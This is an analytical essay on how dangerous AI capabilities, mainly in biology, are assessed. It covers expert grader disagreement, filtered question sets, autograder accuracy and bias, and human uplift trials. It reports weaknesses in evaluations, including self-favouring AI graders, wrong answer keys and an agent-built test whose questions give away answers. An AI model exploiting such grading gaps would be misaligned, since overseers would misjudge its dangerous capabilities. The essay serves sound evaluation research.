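Some of the best data come from HealthBench, an OpenAI test in which physicians judge whether a model's reply to a health question meets a stated criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. Scientific conferences have a longer record. In 2021 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) compared the committees' decisions on 882 papers. *PRAIB* (2026) reports how closely individual reviewers' scores agreed at NeurIPS and at ICLR, a similar conference.

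| Work graded | Who is compared | Split decisions | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies in HealthBench | Usually two physicians | 22.5% | About 0.36 |
| Papers at NeurIPS 2021 | Two committees | 23.0% | About 0.34 |
| Papers at ICLR | Individual reviewers | Not applicable (scores) | 0.32–0.37 |
| Papers at NeurIPS | Individual reviewers | Not applicable (scores) | 0.18–0.26 |

The figures for individual reviewers are alphas. The other two are rough calculations from the share of split decisions and the overall pass rate, which was 77% in HealthBench and 23% at NeurIPS.

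Agreement was low. One NeurIPS committee would have rejected about half the papers that the other accepted. The experts still agreed more often than they would have by chance, and many of their disagreements were over borderline papers. The committees made inconsistent decisions on 23% of papers, or 16% without counting disagreements where one committee marked the paper as a near miss or a narrow acceptance. They agreed least about which papers were exceptional. One committee recommended 29 papers for special presentation and the other recommended 25, with only three papers in common.

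Experts should therefore find a model harder to grade as it approaches a danger threshold. The thresholds for rare expert skill may be especially difficult to apply, since graders must recognise outstanding work. The comparison with conferences is imperfect, because conference reviewers have to judge whether a paper is interesting. Experts may agree more often on whether a laboratory procedure would work, which is a narrower question.

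Even when a test has an answer key, experts can disagree about the key. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes 2,500 very hard academic questions that a program can mark. In a final audit of 200 questions, experts disputed 15.4% of the answers, even after the question writers had a chance to defend them. The figure was about 18% for a sample from biology, chemistry and health, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to count an answer as disputed. FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for scientists, found that about 29% of the biology and chemistry questions had answers that were wrong or misleading according to published research, as The Decoder reports in *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. In physics, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found 16 incorrect or physically impossible reference answers among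 99 questions, so a model that got all 99 right would score only about 84%.

When human graders disagree, the assessor at least learns that something is uncertain, whereas a program applies a wrong answer key to every model with no sign of the error.

### Why experts disagree

Graders often disagree because they lack information. Physicians who helped build HealthBench had labelled many of its conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Graders disagreed on 13.2% of judgements where nothing was uncertain, but on 28.0% where the conversation was ambiguous or left out relevant facts. A question about metal fatigue in Humanity's Last Exam also leaves out a fact needed to answer it, the maximum number of load cycles. The answer key assumes ten million, though one million is an equally standard choice.

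Assessors can fix many such problems by rewriting the question or the rubric. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen treat difficulty in grading as a sign that the guidance needs work. For instance, if a rubric requires two examples, the question has to ask for two. Narrow criteria also help. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) describes a test in which two actors separately played the same patient. Case-specific criteria ranked the doctors and AI systems fairly consistently across the two actors, while some broad criteria, such as whether the clinician explained things clearly, did not. But rewriting the criteria has limits. In HealthBench, the choice of criterion explained at most 7% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

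Carelessness is another removable cause of disagreement. The reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam spent an estimated three to five minutes on each question, and did not have to check an answer if that would take more than five minutes. An assessor can look for careless grading by giving a grader the same answer twice. But even careful people may judge a hard case differently the second time. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined borderline breast biopsies repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

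Competent, careful graders can have different standards. Physicians grading HealthBench differed more over particular replies than in general strictness, which explained only 2.4% of the variation in marks. Removing the votes of seven unusual graders hardly changed the rate of disagreement. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical test, found that physicians often split over answers that were broadly plausible but left something unsaid, such as when a patient needs emergency care. A laboratory plan that omits a routine step would cause the same kind of disagreement. A virologist who teaches beginners might fail it, while one who works with experienced colleagues might pass it. Both would be right about the people they had in mind, so it helps to tell graders who the plan is for.

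Experts who agree about the biology can also disagree about the danger. For example, they may disagree about whether a determined amateur would fill a gap in a plan or whether the gap would stop almost anyone. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a test of whether AI agents recognise hidden biological hazards, argues that the acceptable level of risk depends on human values and that developers have not agreed on it. Judgements of this kind may be even less consistent than judgements of quality. At NeurIPS, one set of committees flagged 23 papers for ethical review and the other flagged 22, but only three were on both lists.

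Finally, experts may disagree because science hasn't settled the question. This made almost no difference in HealthBench, where physicians split on 13.4% of judgements about unsettled medical questions. Perhaps they could agree that a good reply admits the uncertainty. Among the groups of criteria, disagreement was lowest, at 19.2%, in the one about hedging. Someone grading a plan for a weapon can't just check whether it admits uncertainty, because she has to say whether it would work. The evidence is also limited, since the kind of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest is unexplained.

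Assessors should remove disagreement caused by unclear rubrics or careless grading. Well-briefed, careful graders would still disagree about standards, threats and unsettled science, and pressing them to agree would hide uncertainty that an official deciding on a release ought to know about.

### Dropping the disputed questions

Test writers commonly leave out disputed questions. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers how they handled ambiguous questions, and its example of an acceptable method is to exclude those for which expert reviewers could not agree on one answer. For *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) had 15 specialists write 542 prompts to test whether models refuse dangerous biological requests. Each prompt went through three rounds of review and needed consensus approval. The rules of Humanity's Last Exam go further and prohibit open-ended questions.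 Reviewers must give a score of zero to requests such as "Explain why..." because the organisers can't grade the answers properly.

Dropping a disputed question is sensible in each case, but it changes what the whole test measures. Suppose a writer begins with 100 questions, 60 on textbook knowledge and 40 that need practical judgement. In each round of review, experts dispute 5% of the textbook questions and 40% of the judgement questions, and the writer drops whatever they dispute. After three rounds, about 51 textbook questions and 9 judgement questions are left, so the share that needs judgement has fallen from 40% to 14%. Real reviewers' objections would overlap from round to round, so the true effect would probably be smaller, but in the same direction.

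This filtering happens before anyone decides how to score the answers. An assessor who gave the remaining 60 questions to a panel of experts would still be testing mostly settled, written-down knowledge. The experts would also agree rather well, because the questions that divided experts had already been removed. High agreement on a finished test is therefore weak evidence that experts agree about the field. This applies to the alphas of 0.75 to 0.90 that Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen report, which come from finished sets of questions.

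The lost questions may be the ones that matter most. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes specialised expertise and tacit knowledge, the kind people gain by doing the work, as one of the most important historical barriers to biological weapons. Tacit knowledge is hard to defend to a reviewer. Phan and colleagues deliberately included questions based on contributors' own experiments, which outsiders often can't check in the literature. An audit that relies on published research, as FutureHouse's did, would count an answer to such a question as wrong if a paper contradicted it, even if the paper was mistaken.

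Writers could keep disputed questions in a separate set and have several experts grade the answers. Borgohain and Mariathas likewise suggest reporting results separately for agreed and contested cases, which would show whether a model is good at the subject or shares the views of one group of experts.

### What a panel can fix

The usual reply to worries about disagreement is to hire more graders and average their marks. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how much this helps. Let *r* be the reliability of a single grader, meaning the share of the variation in marks that comes from real differences between the answers. The reliability of the average of *k* graders is then

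*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

A single-grader reliability of 0.5 is realistic for difficult work. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) estimates that a paper's quality explained 38% to 58% of the variation in ICLR reviewers' scores, depending on the year. The costs below are for the 200 answers in the earlier cost example.

| Graders per answer | Reliability | Cost per model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | $60,000 |
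| 3 | 0.75 | $180,000 |
| 5 | 0.83 | $300,000 |
| 9 | 0.90 | $540,000 |

Using three graders instead of one is a large improvement, but each additional grader adds less. If one grader starts at Huang's lowest estimate, 0.38, three would reach only 0.65 and five 0.75. Even so, an assessor with enough money and specialists can greatly reduce ordinary disagreement.

The formula assumes that graders make their mistakes independently. If they share a mistake, averaging doesn't remove it. Suppose each grader's marks are typically off by 10 points for reasons particular to that grader and by 8 points for a reason they all share, such as a false belief from the same textbook. With *k* graders, the typical error of the average is √(8² + 10²/*k*). The error is about 12.8 points with one grader and 9.2 with five, and it never falls below 8. Agreement statistics can't detect the shared error, and a panel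 that shares many false beliefs will look more reliable because of them.

Academic virologists grading the same work might all underrate a method that is routine in industry. An assessor can reduce such shared errors by choosing graders with different training, but she first has to decide who qualifies. Liu and colleagues point out that there is no consensus on who counts as an expert in biology tasks that involve programming, and that different groups will perform differently.

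Even unanimous decisions can be unreliable. In 24 cases at NeurIPS, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite decisions. A lone dissenter may also be right. When experts audited Humanity's Last Exam, sometimes only one reviewer knew of the decades-old paper or basic concept needed to confirm the answer, and a majority vote would have discarded that knowledge.

### Comparing, discussing and reporting the spread

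Assessors can also ask a panel for pairwise comparisons, in which graders say which of two answers is better. This removes disagreement caused by differences in general strictness, since a harsh grader and a lenient one can still prefer the same answer, but it may not remove much other disagreement. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) used reviews of 26,731 conference submissions to calculate that a second reviewer would agree with the first about which of two papers was better 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That figure is based on scores from ordinary reviews, so graders who saw two answers side by side might do better. Comparisons also produce only a ranking, and the best of several models may still be harmless. To apply a threshold, the assessor would have to include an answer that experts had already placed exactly at the threshold.

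Discussion before scoring lets graders share facts, such as the forgotten paper, but it also encourages them to conform. Research that Huang summarises found that disagreement among ICLR reviewers fell by about 9–10% after authors replied to the reviews, and that reviewers at another conference moved their scores towards their colleagues'. This convergence doesn't necessarily make the scores more accurate. At NeurIPS, the correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.575 before the authors' replies and the discussion, and 0.586 afterwards. If discussion had mainly corrected mistakes, the two committees should have agreed noticeably more afterwards.

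Graders can get most of the benefit of discussion by scoring alone, exchanging facts and reasons, and then scoring alone again. The assessor should keep both sets of scores. The first set shows how much experts differ when they grade independently, and comparing it with the second shows how the discussion changed the scores.

An assessor can report the spread of opinion along with the average, whichever method she uses. Suppose all three graders pass 40% of a model's answers, at least two pass 55%, and at least one passes 70%. If a pass rate of 60% would be dangerous, the model is cleared under a majority vote, but that decision depends on trusting the majority. The official should see all three numbers. Publishing the spread takes almost no extra work once the experts have done the grading, but it requires enough graders to show how opinion varies. In HealthBench, 94% of cases had exactly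 two graders, so nearly every disagreement was a tie.

### Graders who know less than the model

All of these methods depend on experts knowing enough to judge the answers. But Zhang and colleagues write in their introduction that people are reaching a point where even experts "can no longer reliably evaluate LLM performance" (LLM stands for large language model). They cite no evidence for this, and their study did not measure how well experts grade.

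The study offers indirect reasons to doubt experts as graders. Experts scored only 31% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, while novices with AI models scored 41%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, experts without AI scored 22% and novices with AI scored 28%. Zhang and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that a leading model beat 94% of expert virologists on questions within their own specialities.

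But those low scores understate the experts' ability. A person gets the point for a virology question only by judging every statement in it correctly. With six statements, an expert who is right about each one 78% of the time, independently, would get the whole question right only 22% of the time. The experts also had just 15 to 30 minutes per question and couldn't consult colleagues, whereas the experts who wrote the answer keys had more time. Recognising a good answer is also easier if the model has to give its reasons and references.

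Graders who are right 78% of the time could still distort a model's score. Suppose they pass 80% of correct answers but also 30% of wrong ones, because the wrong ones sound convincing. A model that is right 30% of the time then scores 45%, and a model that is right 90% of the time scores 75%. Graders who can't quite follow the work thus overrate weak models and underrate strong ones. If the danger threshold were 80%, they would mistakenly judge the stronger model safe. A larger panel would help only if different answers fooled different members.

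An assessor could test Zhang and colleagues' claim by collecting answers from several generations of models to questions that experiments have already settled. Experts who don't know the outcomes would then mark the answers, and the assessor would record how often they marked them correctly. If the experts' accuracy fell with each new generation, that would support the claim. Until someone runs this test, the claim is a plausible warning, strongest for short, difficult questions on which experts already do badly.

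When an experiment can show whether a model's method works, the grader doesn't need to know more than the model. A biologist can see whether the cells grew without understanding why the model chose an unusual method. Nobody can responsibly run such an experiment for a new weapon, so the assessor has to rely on experts' opinions about whether it would work, even though this may be the case where experts are least able to tell.

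## Whether AI graders remove the need for easily checked tasks

An AI model can grade a page of laboratory advice in seconds, for less than a cent. If its grades were as good as a specialist's, assessors would have little practical reason to prefer tasks with an answer key. They could set long, open-ended work and have a model grade it. Whether they can do this for dangerous capabilities depends on how accurate the model's grades are and how much expert time it takes to check their accuracy.

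### How the UK institute builds an autograder

In an account of the UK institute's methods from before February 2025, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen say that having experts grade every response is "too expensive and time-consuming to be practical". Experts still start the process by writing each question and guidance on what makes an answer correct, partly correct or incorrect. The "partly correct" grade gives early warning that a model is getting close to answering correctly. People or AI systems then try the questions, and the institute revises the questions and guidance together, usually for two or three rounds.

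The institute's sample prompt for the grading model attributes the answer to a scientist and instructs the grader to reason step by step before picking a grade. The grader must accept synonyms and paraphrases. It must also give refusals a separate grade, so that assessors can distinguish a model that refuses to answer from one that is unable to. Refusals include evasive replies that offer a safer alternative, and the grader must use this grade whenever it is unsure whether a reply is a refusal.

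Staff tune the autograder's prompt on one set of answers and test it on another, comparing the autograder's marks with those of experts, who typically have doctorates in the subject. Asking the autograder for its reasoning and showing it some marked examples helped most. Grading each answer several times and taking the most common grade helped less, and more than ten repeats added very little. These comparisons produced the alphas of 0.75 to 0.90 mentioned earlier. Staff also check whether the autograder gives higher marks than the experts to answers from a particular source. If the usual check on 50 of a new model's answers shows poor agreement, they tune the autograder again.

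The AI Security Institute has continued to use question sets of this kind. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models reached the institute's expert baseline on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024 and now exceed it by up to 60%. The institute also tests whether models can write laboratory protocols and help when an experiment goes wrong.

### How accurate the marks are

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND study by Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), compared five grading methods on four sets of work that experts had already marked: school essays, replies to harmful requests, answers to biology questions, and records of AI agents trying to order DNA through a supplier's software. The simplest method, putting the whole rubric and the answer into one prompt, did best overall. The other four had a model rewrite the rubric first, checked one item at a time, split the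 rubric into weighted parts, or used a program to search for better wording. Checking one item at a time sometimes helped smaller models. The automatic search often made grading much worse, perhaps because it had adapted too closely to artificial practice examples.

On the harmful requests and the DNA orders, the single rubric reduced the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with weaker autograders. Dev and colleagues did not compare it with people on those tasks. On the essays and the biology answers, they compared their best autograder with three non-experts per set. Its marks differed from the experts' by an average of 13% of the scale on essays and 12% on biology, while the non-experts' marks differed by 16% and 19%. After adjusting for differences between individual graders, the autograder's advantage in biology was 1.5 points and not statistically significant.

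According to the study's appendix, a non-expert took four hours to mark the 48 biology answers and cost $240, at $60 an hour. GPT-4.1 marked them in 16 seconds for about 16 cents, or 1/1,500 of the price. At the rates of a crowd-work website, human marking would still have cost about 400 times as much as GPT-4.1. These figures leave out the cost of the experts' marks, which were needed to check how well both kinds of grader did.

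This is weak evidence about dangerous capabilities. The non-experts in biology were research assistants who had taken at most an introductory university course, and assessors would not ask them to judge a plan for a weapon. All 48 answers came from Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023. The graders were also old models, from the generation of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Current models are probably better graders, but they would also have much better answers to grade. Persaud and colleagues, who created the biology set, had found an autograder about equal to experts, but they called the result preliminary and recommended a more rigorous study.

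*GDPval* compares an AI grader with experts more directly, on realistic office work. Pairs of experts comparing a model's work with a person's agreed 70.8% of the time, with half credit when only one of them called it a tie. An autograder based on GPT-5 agreed with experts 65.7% of the time. If chance agreement is 50%, the autograder achieved only about three-quarters of the experts' agreement beyond chance. OpenAI still recommends expert grading for the test.

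OpenAI also excluded 12 of the 220 public tasks, about 5%, because the autograder couldn't mark them reliably. The autograder had no internet access, could run programs only in Python, displayed some fonts wrongly and had trouble with sounds other than speech. An assessor who drops the tasks an autograder can't handle is still choosing tasks because they are easy to score, although the autograder gives her a much wider range to choose from.

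AI graders can also improve tests that already have an answer key. In *Grading the Grader*, Zheng and Hsu (2026) gave an AI agent 153 data-analysis questions, each with a single number as its answer. One person read all the transcripts and found that the agent had answered 72 correctly. Of these, a simple program that took the last number in the agent's output marked only 19 as correct, a more careful program marked 62, and an AI grader marked 70. None of the three graders marked a wrong answer as correct. An assessor who used the simplest program would have reported a success rate of 12% instead of 47%, and underestimating success is the dangerous kind of error when arguing that a model lacks a capability.

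When the agent's output was long or unclear, the software prompted the agent to state just the number. Without these follow-up prompts, even the AI grader would have found only 25 of the 72 correct answers.

### Long plans and fatal errors

Autograders have more trouble with long plans, which are closer to the work that worries assessors. *Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, describes a UK institute test in which a model writes complete instructions for a laboratory project. A good answer is about ten times as long as an answer to one of the institute's ordinary questions and would take an expert several hours to write. In the published example, the model must explain how to make a petunia resistant to a pesticide without letting the new gene spread through pollen.

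A long plan can be nearly all correct and still useless. Suppose a rubric for the student's milk experiment has 20 items, and a model's plan covers 19 of them. The plan includes diluting the milk tenfold but omits multiplying the result by ten. It scores 95%, but if the student follows it, her protein figure will be a tenth of what it should be.

The institute deals with this by giving each plan two scores. One adds up points for everything useful in the plan. The other runs from 0 to 10, and a plan reaches a level only if it meets every requirement of that level and those below it. Any plan that scores below 5 lacks something essential. This second score catches the omission of an essential step if the rubric's author thought to list it, but is less likely to catch an added step that ruins the plan. For example, a plan could contain all 20 items and also tell the student to dilute her reference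 solutions without changing their labels, which would spoil the comparison. Pencharz and colleagues say their autograder can't check facts and occasionally gives credit for information that isn't in the plan.

The autograder passed 86% of the petunia plans by o1-preview, the strongest model tested. When experts re-marked a small sample of plans that the autograder had passed, they lowered the score of more than 70%. Many of the plans used a generic vector (the DNA that carries the new gene into the plant), but the rubric required a specific one. The experts were following the same rubric, so they weren't just applying higher standards of their own. A lower score isn't necessarily a failing one, but if 70% of o1-preview's passes had become failures, its pass rate would have been about 26%.

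The experts' marks may not have been a better guide to what would happen in a laboratory. Pencharz and colleagues themselves ask whether naming the vector makes success any more likely. They could change the rubric either way, but they find such problems hard to foresee, because new ones appear as models write more detailed plans. Little of the work on one task's rubric carries over to the next.

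A lenient autograder errs on the side of caution, but it will still mark down a plan that uses a valid method missing from the rubric. The institute's usual check wouldn't reveal this, because its two experts re-mark only plans that the autograder passed, five per task. That is a sensible way to investigate alarming results, but to support a claim that a model can't do a task, experts would also have to read plans that the autograder failed.

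### How much checking a new model needs

How much an autograder saves depends on how many answers there are. In the earlier cost example, having experts mark all 200 attempts costs $180,000 per model. If they mark only 50 attempts to check an autograder, the cost falls to $45,000, and ten experts can finish in one week instead of four.

But the institute's 50 answers are for a single question set. If the 40 tasks came from four fields and the assessor wanted 50 expert-marked answers in each, experts would have to mark all 200 attempts, and the autograder would save them no time. With 300 short questions and five answers to each, experts would mark only 50 of 1,500 answers, or about 3%. Autograders therefore save the most expert time on large sets of short answers and the least on small sets of long projects.

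Even 50 marked answers may be too few to support a claim about safety. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) proposes using an AI judge's estimated error rates to certify that a model's failure rate is below a safety threshold, which agreement statistics alone can't do. The simplest correction for a grader's errors is

*p* = (*q* − *v*) / (*u* − *v*)

where *p* is the true share of good answers, *q* the share that the autograder passes, *u* its pass rate for good answers and *v* its pass rate for bad ones. If it passes 80% of good answers, 10% of bad ones and 24% of a new model's answers, then about 20% of the model's answers are good.

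Suppose the 80% comes from an expert-marked sample of 50 answers, in which the autograder passed eight of the ten good ones. The 95% confidence interval for *u* then runs from about 49% to 94%, so the true share of good answers could be as low as 17% or as high as 36%, even if *v* were known exactly. If 30% would be dangerous, the assessor can't conclude that the model is safe. A less capable model makes the problem worse, since a sample of its answers might contain no good ones, and the assessor then wouldn't know whether the autograder would pass a good answer. She could ask specialists to write good answers for it to mark, but that takes more of their time, and on a dangerous subject it means writing instructions that work.

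Assessors also have to repeat the check as models improve. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen warn that an autograder that does well on a weak model's answers may not do well on a strong model's. The stronger model may use an approach that the rubric's author didn't foresee, or make mistakes that are harder to see. *Noisy but Valid* notes that even strong AI judges can disagree with people when the answers differ from those the judges were tested on.

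Experts may know less than the model in these checks too. The AI Security Institute reports average expert scores of 48% on its chemistry questions and 38% on its biology questions, and models now score far higher. A rubric makes up for this gap only when its author foresaw the answer.

### Graders that resemble the models they grade

If a grading model and the model under test learned from similar text, they may share some errors, and the grader would then pass wrong answers that contain them. This usually makes the tested model look too capable, so it matters less for inability arguments than for comparisons between companies. The *GDPval* grader agreed least closely with experts on work by OpenAI's own more capable models, and OpenAI connects this with evidence that models favour their own answers. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen found no such favouritism with their autograders, and suggest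 this is because their grading was less subjective. Detailed guidance may therefore give some protection.

Pencharz and colleagues run the grader ten times on each plan and take the median score, and they can use graders from several model families. As with a panel of experts, these steps don't remove a mistake that all the graders share.

Researchers at the UK institute have since developed a way to look for several biases at once. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, treat each mark as the result of several influences, roughly

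score = average + grader + model + (grader × model) + length

The "grader" term shows whether one grader is stricter than another across all models, which an assessor can correct for. The "grader × model" term shows whether a grader is unusually generous to one particular model, which would distort a comparison. The "length" term shows whether longer answers get higher marks. The method also gives an uncertainty range for each effect and for agreement statistics such as alpha. The paper's examples use simulated data, so they show how to find a bias but don't measure the bias of the institute's graders. To find out whether an autograder is too generous by human standards, an assessor still needs experts to mark some of the same answers.

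### What AI agents choose on a budget

If AI graders had removed the pressure towards easily checked tasks, a test designer who had one would not need to avoid open-ended tasks. *EvalResearchBench* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing this, with AI agents as the designers. Each of nine agents had three hours and a limited budget to build a test of at least 100 questions on coding, office work and reasoning. The test was meant to reproduce the results of 14 established benchmarks at a much lower cost. The agents could pay for AI graders from the same budget they used to try out their questions.

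The agent that ran on DeepSeek V4 Pro chose to grade with fixed programs because this kept the test cheap. Some of its questions gave away the answer, including one that asked for a count of letters and supplied the exact text that the reply should contain. Models scored close to the maximum on its coding and office tasks, so the test barely distinguished them. It ranked 63.5% of model pairs in the same order as the established benchmarks did, compared with 68.3% for a random sample of public questions from sources chosen by people.

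Cheap grading didn't always produce a bad test, however. The agent that ran on Grok 4.7 also used only programs to grade, and its test agreed with the benchmarks on 74.9% of pairs, the best result. Running it on the whole panel of models cost $8.63. A test by Claude Fable 5.1, which included longer professional tasks and an AI grader with rubrics, cost $109.41 and agreed on 67.8% of pairs. The AI grader accounted for $34 of that and producing the answers for $75, so open-ended work would be expensive to run even if grading cost almost nothing.

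Grok's test has a serious weakness as evidence that a model can't do something. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra all scored 100% on its office tasks, but between 71% and 82% on Fable's. A test on which the best models get perfect scores can't show the upper limit of their abilities, even if it ranks a mixed group of models well.

Each agent had only one attempt, so their ranking could be partly due to luck. None of the benchmarks measured a dangerous capability, and the agents may have picked up human habits from their training. Still, the DeepSeek agent's choice suggests that a tight budget can favour easily checked tasks even when no human grader is involved.

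AI agents might nevertheless take over some of the work of revising rubrics. In a trial of its own test, GPT-6 Astra found that an answer had lost a point for omitting a figure the question didn't require, and it corrected the question. It also loosened a rubric that accepted only one design for an open-ended task. But when METR had models design evaluations in its tests, it found none of them useful, so people will probably have to supervise this work for now.

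### Pressures that autograders relieve or move

Autograders greatly reduce the cost and time of marking large numbers of answers. An assessor with 1,500 answers to mark by Friday can therefore ask for written explanations instead of using multiple choice. Specialists still have to write the rubrics before the model arrives and check the autograder afterwards. If each answer takes two hours to mark, ten experts could mark 50 answers once in three working days, but not three times.

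Autograders also make it easier to compare results over time. A saved model with a fixed prompt will apply much the same standard next year, as long as its owner keeps it available. An assessor who changes the grader can have the new one mark all the old answers. Re-marking 47,000 attempts, the number in METR's data, would cost about $160 at RAND's price of a third of a cent per answer. It would cost $3.1 million at the $66 per attempt that Starace and colleagues estimated for judging a replicated research paper, not much less than the $3.6 million estimated earlier for experts. Prices have fallen since 2025, but a grader that has to inspect a whole project will still cost more than one that reads a paragraph.

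An autograder applies whatever view its rubric contains, so it doesn't settle disagreements among experts, though it may be consistent enough to make a disputed question look settled. Pencharz and colleagues acknowledge that a small group of experts decided what counted as a workable plan, and they would prefer a larger group. With an autograder, experts have to argue only once, when they write the rubric, rather than over every answer. But the results won't show their disagreement unless the assessor records it, for example by having the autograder mark each answer against two rival rubrics.

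For short written answers, autograders have removed much of the reason to prefer an answer key. For long projects, the same few specialists who would have done the marking must now write rubrics and check the grader. Assessors who can't get enough of these specialists' time will still be tempted to choose tasks whose rubrics are easy to write.

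## Assessments that relied on expert judgement or whole tasks

A few groups have run assessments that require specialists, laboratory space or months of work. RAND published one of the first in January 2024. Teams of about three people played attackers planning a biological attack. Each team had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per person, and used either the internet alone or the internet and an AI model. Experts scored the viability of the plans and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. There were only about a dozen teams, so only a very large difference would have been detectable. RAND's graders judged whether a team could combine facts into a coherent plan, which a quiz on the same facts would not have measured.

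OpenAI published a larger experiment in the same month. Fifty biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about making a biological threat, and half of each group had access to GPT-4. Experts scored the answers out of ten. On average, access to GPT-4 was associated with accuracy scores 0.88 points higher for the biologists and 0.25 points higher for the students. Neither difference was statistically significant, and with 25 people in each group, differences of that size could easily have been due to chance.

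In both studies the experts judged text. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) notes that most public studies with human participants also assessed text. The few that tested hands-on laboratory work had ten participants or fewer, or covered only a short task.

### A laboratory trial without expert graders

Hong and colleagues, most of whom work at Active Site in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the 153-participant trial discussed earlier. The participants were mostly undergraduates and had almost no laboratory experience. A statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with safety filters off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone came to a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025.

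The participants had five tasks, including measuring small volumes accurately, keeping cells alive and assembling pieces of DNA. Together the tasks model a multistage procedure from virology, but the researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate so that the products couldn't add up to anything dangerous. They gave the participants goals and safety training but no instructions. Participants had to work out which materials they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

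The trial involved a long course of work that was much more realistic than any quiz, yet the grading was about as mechanical as a test suite's. No expert had to judge the quality of what participants produced, because staff could measure it. A machine counted the living cells, for example, and DNA sequencing showed whether an assembled piece matched its target. Two couriers collected the samples and mixed the two groups' work together, so the staff who measured it didn't know who had used AI.

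People still had to decide what counted as success. On the second day, the researchers added an easier standard for the measuring task because so few participants were meeting the original one, which they had to do before moving on. After the trial, but before they learned who had used AI, the researchers lowered the threshold for another task to a level their own staff could reach.

The trial was expensive even with mechanical grading. Participants attended 37 sessions on average, or about 22,600 hours across the whole group. They were paid by the hour, and at an assumed $20 an hour, their pay would come to about $450,000. That is two and a half times the cost of expert judging for one model in the earlier example, and staff, equipment and materials would add to it. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* puts the price of GPQA, a set of hard science questions that a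 program can score, at about $100,000, and says this shocked many academics in 2024.

The main outcome was completing the three tasks at the core of the procedure. Four of the 77 novices with AI models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% without models and 40% with them, and a survey of specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%.

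So few people finished that the trial couldn't have detected a moderate benefit from AI. With five successes in the group without AI, the group with AI would have needed about 13 for the difference to be statistically significant. Even a doubling of the completion rate, to ten successes, would not have been significant.

The partial results are less reassuring than the main one. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of these steps, the completion rate was higher in the group with models. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models make success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible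 range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a fivefold effect, but it does little to rule out a twofold one.

### What the benchmarks had missed

Hong and colleagues chose the AI models partly for their high scores on biology benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test. In the laboratory, the models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. The novices mostly couldn't spot the models' mistakes, though a virologist might have. Benchmarks don't test whether a novice using the model would notice its errors.

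Participants also used the models less well than a test designer would. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded a picture, even though much laboratory work consists of judging whether something looks right. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, participants with models lost some faith in them, while those without models came to believe more strongly that AI would have helped.

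The novices who used the models more heavily did no better at cell culture, which counts against the simplest version of the idea that novices needed more practice with AI. Perhaps some skills, such as keeping cells free of contamination, are easier to learn from a video.

The trial also left out parts of the real work, including obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the separate tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, since better-trained users or better tools might get more out of the same models.

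They published on 18 February 2026, nearly eight months after the first session. A developer in a hurry may skip human studies. Parv Mahajan writes in a forum comment that Anthropic ran no uplift studies on Claude Opus 5 because it didn't have time. Opus 5 had matched or beaten Mythos 5 on nearly every automated benchmark in this area. Anthropic still judged it probably less dangerous, because it was a weaker model in general and an early version had done worse on one long biological task. Mahajan agrees with the conclusion but calls the reasoning "deeply flawed". If his account is right, Anthropic favoured a single qualitative impression over the automated results without running the study that might have settled the matter.

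### Novices working at a screen

Zhang and colleagues published an uplift study in the same month, with a very different result. Their 57 novices worked on computers, not in a laboratory. Ten of them, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with AI models and without them. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one longer task each, either with models or without. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

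Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four question sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores, novices with models also outscored the experts, who worked without AI and within the time limits described earlier.

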